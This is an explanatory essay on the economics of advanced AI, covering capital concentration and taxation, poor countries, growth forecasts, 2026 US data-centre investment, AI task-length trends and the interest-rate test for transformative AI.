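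Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel about an experiment that tested the preference for human work with real money. People paid much more for a one-off art print when they believed a person, rather than AI, had made it. When they heard that there were 500 copies, they paid much less for the human-made print but the same for the AI one. Imas thinks buyers of the single print valued a connection with the artist. If other human work resembles the print, mass production would destroy much of its value, so the income would be spread among many workers instead of going to a few stars. One experiment with art prints is weak evidence for that, and Imas says economists lack the data to tell which jobs customers would pay to keep human.

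He expects the preference to matter in ordinary jobs as well as the arts. A doctor might leave the paperwork and most of the diagnosis to machines but still deliver the news and support the patient. Restrepo doubts that patients would insist on this if the AI were good enough, and asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor because it lacked "the human touch". But parents in his example must choose between better treatment and a human doctor, and a hospital could offer the machine's diagnosis and a human doctor's company together.

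Trammell raises a different doubt in the same interview. Somebody in medieval Mongolia might have predicted that people would soon have enough horses, yoghurt and tents, and would spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people invented new things to buy, and singers' share of spending stayed negligible. He expects this to happen again, though he thinks it could go either way.

### Who owns the machines

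Low wages would not necessarily make people poor. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom observed that people, unlike the horses that engines replaced, can own capital. If people kept their capital, total human income could soar even without wages. Each person's income would then depend on how much capital they owned.

Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, argue that ownership would become increasingly concentrated. The economist Thomas Piketty claimed that inequality tends to grow because rich people save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think this was wrong about the past, because production needed both workers and machines. A worker with two hands has little use for a third hammer, so when the rich saved more, returns fell and wages rose.

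Full automation would remove that correction, because adding machines would no longer make each one less useful. Suppose two families start with equal capital and earn 28% a year on it. If one reinvests 90% of its income and the other 50%, the first will be about 108 times as rich as the second after 50 years.

Wealth is already very unequal. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is zero if everyone has the same amount and one if a single person has everything. Trammell and Patel put the US coefficient at 0.42 for income, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for shares in companies. The richest 1% of Americans own 54% of publicly traded shares, and the poorer half own 1%. Housing makes up about half of what the poorer half own, and it is of little use for making robots. Trammell and Patel suggest that the income coefficient might settle at about 0.95 if everyone saved the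 same fraction and earned the same return. The highest ever recorded for a country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

Inequality could keep growing from there, because some people save more than others and large investors can make better investments. Private companies, which most people can't invest in, held 8% of US corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now. New fortunes would become rarer once AI systems did the work of entrepreneurs, and an heir who spent a fortune could never earn it back. Trammell and Patel conclude that nearly everything would eventually belong to those who were rich at the start, saved the most and took the right amount of risk, or to their heirs.

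The argument depends on owners keeping control of their wealth for generations. One reader of the essay objected that the capital would end up with AI systems rather than today's rich families, because AI systems would understand new kinds of investment better than any person could. Wars, expropriation and changes in the law have also wiped out many old fortunes. Trammell and Patel recognise that such shocks limit inequality but suspect that AI could make them rarer.

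Very high profits from one kind of machine should not last as long as high land rents, because manufacturers can build more machines but nobody can respond to high rents by making more land. Korinek and Suh find that when AI suddenly becomes able to do many new tasks, the owners of scarce chips earn exceptional returns only until manufacturers have built enough chips. After that, chips earn the same return as other capital.

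### Taxing capital

To limit inequality, Trammell and Patel favour a worldwide tax on capital that takes a larger share from larger fortunes, though they accept that it would slow growth. In the formula g = sA − d, with A at 1 and 5% depreciation, a tax that reduced reinvestment from 80% to 60% of output would cut growth from 75% to 55% a year. They expect taxes on large inheritances to do less harm, because people seem to care less about what they leave their heirs than about what they can spend themselves.

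Such taxes would be hard to enforce in one country because investors can build their next factory elsewhere. If an investor starts with equal amounts of capital at home and abroad and invests all the returns abroad, it takes about eight years at a 5% return to have twice as much abroad as at home, and less than a year at a 100% return. Robot factories also don't need an educated workforce nearby, so they could go almost anywhere.

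Land is easier to tax because its owners cannot move it. Trammell and Patel object that a land tax could raise only about 5% of income, too little to stop the largest fortunes from pulling ahead. The revenue could still help everyone else a great deal. If output rose 100-fold and land kept its share of income, that 5% would be five times today's world output.

The economist Brian Albrecht disputes both the forecast and the tax in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Economic Forces, 2026). He argues that labour's share can fall to zero only if machines replace people perfectly or capital keeps earning enough to attract more saving, however much capital already exists. He thinks rapid progress makes the second condition harder to meet, because new models make old machines obsolete. If machines lose 30% of their value each year and savers want a 3% return, capital has to earn at least 33% a year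 forever.

That is a high bar for an economy in which capital is worth three years' output, since A is then just 33%. It is much easier to clear in a fully automated industry that produces nearly its own capital's value every year. Obsolescence also differs from wear, because an obsolete machine still works but has lost value to a better or cheaper one. If machines get 25% cheaper each year, each dollar invested buys a third more of them than a year earlier, so the return on new investment tends to rise. Albrecht is right that a very low share is easier to reach than zero, but workers would be little better off with 1% of income than with none.

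His objection to the tax is stronger. Suppose savers insist on earning 5% after tax. If the government takes half, they will supply capital only to projects that earn at least 10%. Firms then use fewer machines, which makes each worker less productive and lowers wages. An international agreement would not prevent this, because people can avoid the tax by saving less. But wages fall only if workers still need machines. If machines are perfect substitutes for workers, each worker adds the same amount to output however few machines there are, so a capital tax would slow growth but not reduce pay.

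Economic Forces also cites the economist Basil Halperin's point that governments could tax consumption or land instead. In a note added in January 2026, Trammell and Patel agree that a flat tax on consumption, with the revenue paid out equally to everyone, would not discourage saving. It would support people without wages but would not stop capital ownership from becoming concentrated.

Imas worries that people who lived on a government payment would depend on whoever was in power, and sees an advantage in giving them shares instead. Choosing the shares is difficult, because today's leading AI company might be worthless in ten years. In his conversation with Patel, Trammell suggests that a government could raise money from a broad tax and buy shares across the market.

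### Poor countries and owners of resources

For about 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest. They had plenty of workers who could produce much more with imported equipment and methods. If machines no longer need those workers, Trammell and Patel expect this catch-up to slow or end. A country with a tenth as much capital per person as the United States would still have about a tenth of its income per person, even if both grew very fast. It might also lose its export markets if rich countries could make the same goods without cheap labour.

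Ores, energy and sunny land would give some countries another source of income. American companies are already building data centres in the Gulf states for their energy rather than their workers. If world output rose 100-fold and rents on land and other natural resources still made up 5% of income, a small desert country with 2% of the world's natural resources would receive rents equal to a tenth of today's world output.

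Natural resources are unevenly spread, and the people who live near them often don't own them. Foreigners own about half of South Africa's resources. A country that sold its mines or deserts cheaply before automation would miss most of the later gain in their value.

Countries without valuable land could buy foreign shares early. At a return of 28% a year, $100 invested for each citizen would grow to about $14,000 in 20 years if the fund reinvested everything. Trammell recommends that developing countries start now, either through national funds or by subsidising their citizens' purchases. Imas adds that an ordinary index fund will be enough if AI, like electricity, benefits companies everywhere. If the profits stay with a few private developers, as they largely did with social media, poor countries may find it hard to buy a share.

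### States that need fewer people

A small country could become a great power if it had enough raw materials and automated its industry early. Binder points out that it would need few workers to make weapons and few soldiers to use them.

Binder also warns that governments could lose a reason to listen to their citizens. Governments have always needed people to pay taxes and serve in the army, which has given people some power over their rulers. Rulers who live on oil revenue can often ignore the public, and he fears that automation could put every state in that position.

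Trammell and Patel are less pessimistic. They think redistribution should become easier as long as democracy lasts, since governments would no longer need to let people keep large incomes to encourage hard work. They also argue that people who aren't needed in production can still have power if enough of them can do serious damage. But the threat of violence looks like a weak foundation for democracy. A reader replied that biological weapons threaten people much more than they threaten a state run by machines, and that such a state would have every reason to control a dangerous population.

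Oil states offer some evidence that the outcome depends on the political institutions a country already has. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and remained one afterward. It put much of the revenue into a public fund that invests abroad. But Norway still needs its citizens' work and taxes, so its experience doesn't show whether voters could keep control of a government that needed neither their work nor their taxes.

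## Forecasts and present evidence

In 2024 the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add about 1% to US output over ten years, or 0.1 percentage points to annual growth. Binder expects a fully automated economy to double its physical output roughly every year. The estimates differ mainly because Acemoglu and Binder assume very different kinds of AI.

Acemoglu's paper, *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, estimates how much AI will raise productivity over ten years by multiplying the share of tasks it affects by the average saving on those tasks. AI could help with about 20% of tasks, and firms would find it profitable to use it for about 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. AI saves about 27% of a task's labour cost, and labour is a little over half of the total cost, so the saving per task is about 15%. Productivity therefore rises by 4.6% × 15%, or 0.7%, and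 extra investment brings the gain in output to about 1%. Wells (2026) reports in *Will AI Investments Pay Off?* that Acemoglu concluded "it is difficult to arrive at very large macroeconomic gains" from the tasks that AI models were then meant to do.

The estimate is now mostly of historical interest. The 27% comes from experiments with early chatbots in writing and customer service, and the 23% from a study of computer vision. The method also estimates a one-time increase in output, so it leaves out AI that speeds up research and machines that build more machines.

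In a 2023 review, Erdil and Besiroglu considered whether AI that could replace people in nearly all work would cause explosive economic growth. They weighed nine objections, including regulation, production bottlenecks and the difficulty of making AI do what people want, and judged most unlikely to be decisive. They found explosive growth plausible but thought that nobody should be highly confident of it. They left open how strictly governments would regulate AI, how tight physical bottlenecks would be, how much superhuman abilities would be worth and how quickly automation would spread.

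| Forecast or model | What AI is assumed to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 4.6% of tasks more cheaply, within ten years | 0.1 percentage points a year of extra growth |
| Jones and Tonetti, March 2026 | Takes over the remaining human tasks slowly | Output 3% higher in 2040 |
| GATE, default settings | 30% of tasks | Growth above 20% a year |
| Davidson | Replaces people in production and research | Growth above 30% a year plausible by 2100 |
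| Binder | Every job at a competitive cost | Physical output doubles roughly every year |

Growth forecasts depend on more than their assumptions about AI. GATE predicts fast growth while AI does less than a third of tasks, because it also assumes that investment in computing will soon automate the rest.

### Surveys of economists and forecasters

From mid-October 2025 to the end of February 2026, Mittal, Ceppas de Castro and colleagues (2026) asked four groups how AI would affect the US economy. The groups were 69 prominent economists, 52 specialists from AI companies and policy research, 38 forecasters with very accurate records and 401 ordinary Americans, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*.

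The median respondent in every group expected AI to advance substantially by 2030 and the economy to grow by 2.5% a year. Government agencies and private forecasters typically expect growth of 2.0% in the medium run and 1.7% in the long run. Growing at 2.5% instead of 2.0% would make the economy 13% larger after 25 years, which is a large effect for one technology but far below explosive growth.

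Respondents also had to suppose rapid AI progress, which the survey paper, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, describes as AI that surpasses human performance on "many cognitive and physical tasks". The experts expected substantial economic effects in that case, but the scenario doesn't require AI to surpass humans at every task. If the tasks that become free account for half of income and the elasticity of substitution is 0.3, output rises by 35% and then stops rising. An economist could therefore accept Binder's calculations for full automation and still forecast modest growth in this scenario. To find out whether economists reject an industrial explosion, a survey would have to ask about growth after machines can do every job.

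The answers a survey offers can also affect its results. In one of the institute's surveys, respondents had to pick the nearest of three descriptions of progress by the end of 2030 (slow, moderate or rapid), even if they expected something else.

Most forecasters think that AI able to do all mental work is a long way off. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records in forecasting contests) when AI would outperform the best tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Superforecasters gave an 80% probability that it will happen this century. Forecasts of 2.5% growth for the next few years are therefore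 compatible with explosive growth later.

These dates may prove too late. The same survey asked when AI would complete 80% of software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. Experts said 2030, superforecasters 2028 and the public 2037. All three groups expected the longest task that AI could complete 80% of the time to rise from 1.5 hours to between 3 and 4 hours by the end of 2026. METR reports that the equivalent length for tasks AI completes half the time doubles every 3.6 months. If the 80% length has been doubling at that pace too, it will reach 6 or 7 hours by the end of 2026 and eight hours early in 2027.

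### The US economy in late 2026

So far AI has affected the US economy mainly through spending on data centres. This spending, including the computers inside, is about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP, according to *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026). Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, used the Federal Reserve's main model of the economy to estimate what would have happened without the AI boom.

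| Case | Change in GDP | Change in unemployment (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres alone, third quarter of 2026 | +0.3% | −0.1 |
| Data centres and the rise in share prices, third quarter of 2026 | +0.6% | −0.3 |
| Data centres alone, end of 2028, if extra spending stays at 1.6% of GDP | +0.45% | −0.25 |
| Data centres alone, end of 2028, if extra spending keeps rising by 0.5% of GDP a year | +0.7% | −0.35 |

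The effect on US GDP is small because the United States imports most of the equipment. Spending had risen above its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP, but about 1 percentage point of that went on imports. GDP counts what a country produces, so a server made in Taiwan adds to Taiwan's GDP. It also adds to gross world product (GWP), so US figures understate the effect on the world. Even so, the United States produces only about a quarter of world output, so the extra spending is roughly 0.3% of GWP.

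Furman warns in *What If?* that the Fed's model tends to show small responses, partly because it relies on data from calm periods. His estimates also cover only the extra demand from building data centres and from higher share prices. They leave out any productivity gains from using AI, which he thinks have begun but are "debatable and not large". But the case for explosive growth depends on what the data centres are used for once they are built.

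The United States is building a great deal of computing power but less of nearly everything else that Binder's economy requires. Excluding computers, communications equipment and data centres, private investment fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. Over the past year, spending on factory construction fell by 22%, and spending on offices and warehouses fell by 13% each. An industrial explosion would need machinery, metals and construction to expand first.

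The boom may still be in its early stages. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre costs $41 billion and that planned US projects will require about $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032. That would be 3.6% of GDP a year, a larger share than the railway, electrification or motorway booms took. Capital spending by the five largest buyers has grown from $97 billion in 2020 to over $400 billion in 2025 and a projected $800 billion in 2026, which is more than their operations bring in. They increasingly have to borrow or lease, so how long their spending can keep doubling will depend on lenders as well as engineers.

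AI has had little visible effect on US productivity. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, find that productivity growth has risen in recent years, but mostly before generative AI had spread. They describe AI's effects on jobs as small and mixed, with some evidence of harm to people early in their careers. Demand for AI has pushed up the prices of memory chips and software enough to raise inflation.

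Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, compare industries by how much of their work AI could affect. Productivity has grown faster in finance, information and professional services than in construction or hospitality, but this was also true before AI, and the gap has not clearly widened. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles US GDP, finds in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* that AI raises productivity, but the result is weaker under different assumptions about when AI became widespread. Its baseline estimate also links AI to more employment of young workers, which is hard to reconcile with the evidence of harm to people starting their careers.

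### Why AI can improve faster than output

AI can now complete half of a set of software tasks that take people up to 27 hours, and the length of tasks it can complete at that success rate doubles every few months. US output grows by 2% or 3% a year. Rapid progress in AI is compatible with this rate of economic growth for several reasons.

METR chooses tasks with answers that a computer can check, and AI does worse where success depends on judgement. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, but they rated recent models "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

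Equal percentage gains in time horizon may not be equally hard, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that a 30-minute task is hardly more difficult for AI than a 2-minute one. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes the recent doublings more impressive than the early ones, but a simple extrapolation of the whole curve combines the easier gains with the harder ones.

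The gap is widest in ordinary work. OpenAI published data on its researchers' use of AI in *Research acceleration* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks that take people two to four hours. They complete 79% of checks on training runs but fail 75% of complex programming tasks for the systems that run finished models. Some researchers use up to $23,000 of computing a day on agents, which would come to nearly $6 million over a working year.

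In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares this kind of data with what benchmark scores would suggest. His extrapolation from benchmarks implies that the best models in September 2026 could complete 80% of tasks lasting 26.7 hours. He calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's own figure and 177 times Google's, which puts those figures at about 12 and 9 minutes. Part of the gap is because he compares the best available model with company data that cover other models. When he compares the same models, the benchmark figure is 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's.

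Naam's comparison is harsh because it uses an 80% success rate. At 50%, OpenAI's agents can handle tasks of roughly two hours, so the gap with METR's 27 hours is closer to tenfold. Employees may also give agents some tasks that nobody could do, which would lower the success rate. Still, a company that wants to remove people from a process needs reliability much higher than 50%, so the 80% figure is more relevant to full automation.

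When AI speeds up only one task, the remaining tasks limit how much output rises. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. The formula for two tasks with an elasticity of one half gives this result if coding is 36% of the work of releasing software. In that case, even instant, free coding would raise releases by only 56%. The rest of the work includes deciding what to build, reviewing the code and testing it with customers. Downloads did not rise as much as releases, so some of the additional software may have had little value.

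Many firms barely use AI. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed executives at typical US firms for *AI, Productivity, and Work* and found that AI use was widespread but shallow, with measured gains smaller than the executives perceived. Firms also have to reorganise before a new technology makes them more productive. If a company takes 10 of its 100 employees off their usual work to redesign its processes around AI, its output falls at first, although it is building something valuable that the accounts don't record. Economists call the dip and later recovery in measured productivity the productivity J-curve. Liberty Street Economics (2026), the blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, uses it to explain why measured productivity can weaken during a transition even while technology advances.

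The J-curve makes weak productivity figures less informative, since they would look much the same at first whether or not AI was about to transform the economy. People could also use it to explain away weak figures indefinitely. Electricity and computers took decades to raise productivity, but AI ought to take less time because it can explain to employees how to use it.

### The test from interest rates

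If investors expected explosive growth soon, they would probably act on that belief before it showed up in output. In 2023 the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish proposed looking for it in long-term real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. Their essay, *AGI and the EMH*, takes its name from the efficient-market hypothesis, the theory that prices already reflect what investors know. The test uses the savings formula from the discussion of self-reproducing machines, rearranged as

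r = ρ + ηg

where r is the interest rate, ρ impatience, g the growth of consumption and η how quickly extra consumption loses its value. People who expect to be rich soon have little reason to save and good reason to borrow, so interest rates have to rise until enough of them are willing to lend. Fear that AI will kill everyone has the same effect, because people who may not live to spend their savings put less value on the future. Low rates would therefore be evidence against both outcomes.

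Chow, Halperin and Mazlish found that long-term real interest rates have tended to be higher where people expected faster growth. Because rates were low, they concluded that investors did not expect transformative AI within 30 years. Rates have risen since 2020 and 2021, when they were negative, but 30-year inflation-protected US government bonds still yielded only about 2.5% in 2025.

How much that rules out depends on how sure investors would have to be. Suppose that ρ is 1%, η is 1 and consumption grows by 2% a year for ten years. After that, consumption either continues to grow by 2% or grows by 30% a year for the next 20 years. With p as the probability of explosive growth, the price today of $1 paid in 30 years is

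(1 − p) × e^(−0.9) + p × e^(−6.5)

and the yield follows from the price.

| Probability of explosive growth after ten years | Yield on a 30-year bond |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 10.6% |
| 100% | 21.7% |

A yield of 2.5% is clearly too low for investors to be nearly certain of explosive growth. But a 10% chance of explosive growth would raise the yield by only about a third of a percentage point, which ordinary economic news can easily do. The effect is small because the bond's price mostly reflects the slow-growth case, in which the payout is worth much more to its owner than it would be if everyone became rich. The test can therefore show that investors as a group don't expect explosive growth, but they may still consider it possible.

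A later study, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, looked at changes in rates instead of their level. It examined US bond yields around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields fell on average and stayed lower for weeks. In the paper's model, this means that investors either lowered their growth forecasts or came to see extreme outcomes, good or bad, as less likely. This evidence is modest because the sample contains few releases and other news moved yields in the same weeks.

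The result also depends on who receives the gains. If most of the income went to the owners of machines, workers who expected to lose their wages would want to save more, which would push interest rates down. New goods could also weaken the effect. People who expect money to buy much better things in 20 years, such as a longer life, have more reason to save, even if they will be richer by then. Prices may also adjust late, because an investor who is right about AI but ten years too early can lose a lot of money betting against bonds in the meantime.

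Interest rates could rise because data centres are expensive, even if the data centres never speed up growth, so a rise would not settle the question either. Brainard (2025), a former vice chair of the Federal Reserve, explains that heavy demand for capital from AI companies raises borrowing costs and crowds out investment elsewhere. Government borrowing also affects rates.

Share prices suggest that investors are more optimistic. Furman calculates that seven companies account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of US listed companies since ChatGPT launched in late 2022. Their value has more than tripled, while the rest of the market has risen by about half. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) use capital spending as similar evidence. They argue that the largest technology firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow in line with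 their investment, and work out how large a productivity boom would match the spending. However, a company can earn enormous profits by taking over much existing office work, even in an economy that grows by 3% a year. High share prices are therefore evidence that investors expect AI to be valuable, but not necessarily that they expect it to cause explosive growth.

### Observations that would separate the views

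If output is about to accelerate, some figures should change well before GWP does. The table compares what to expect in the next several years if machines begin to multiply with what to expect if weak links hold growth back.

| Observation | If machines begin to multiply | If weak links hold growth back | Most recent evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment in factories and machine tools | Takes a rising share of all investment | Data centres take most of the increase | US factory construction down 22% in a year |
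| Robots doing factory work | Double every year or faster, even from a large base | Growth slows once the easy jobs are done | About 2,900 humanoids shipped to manufacturers in half a year |
| Electricity production | Doubles in about four years | Grows by a few per cent a year | Large new demand from data centres, but little from new factories |
| Human tasks that machines take over | Around 20% of the remainder each year | Close to the past rate of 1.7% | Fast progress in software, little in physical work |
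| Capital's share of income | Rises towards 100% | May rise, then stays level or falls | Averaged about 35% in US business since 1950 |

Factories and machine tools should provide the earliest signal, because they expand well before total output in Binder's transition model. Orders for machine tools would therefore rise sharply years before national statistics showed a boom. The most useful figure would be the share of investment going into plants where machines do nearly all the work of making other machines. No statistical agency publishes this figure, but it must now be close to zero.

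Data on robots are easier to obtain but can mislead, because shipments of humanoid robots are growing very fast while few of the robots do factory work. The doubling time for robot numbers becomes informative only once the robots' work covers their cost. The number of hours robots work in factories without human help would be a better measure than shipments, and a falling price per hour would show that the next doubling was likely to be quicker.

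Capital's share of income is the least useful of these in the short run. It could rise at first under either view, and in Jones and Tonetti's simulations, paths that end very differently look alike for 75 years. It can also rise for reasons unrelated to automation, such as weaker competition between firms. But if AI took over more and more work while the share stayed near a third for decades, that would be strong evidence against the prediction that machines can replace workers throughout the economy.

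For the years before robots matter, Soto and colleagues recommend watching whether productivity rises faster in the industries most exposed to AI than in others, and whether hiring of young people in those industries changes permanently. A widening productivity gap would show that AI had begun to raise output as well as spending, but not that explosive growth was near, because an economy can get much better at office work and still be short of electricians. The reliability of AI on ordinary tasks is more direct evidence of how close explosive growth is. If the length of the tasks that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew from minutes to days, as benchmarks suggest it should, companies could start to give AI whole jobs instead of parts of them.
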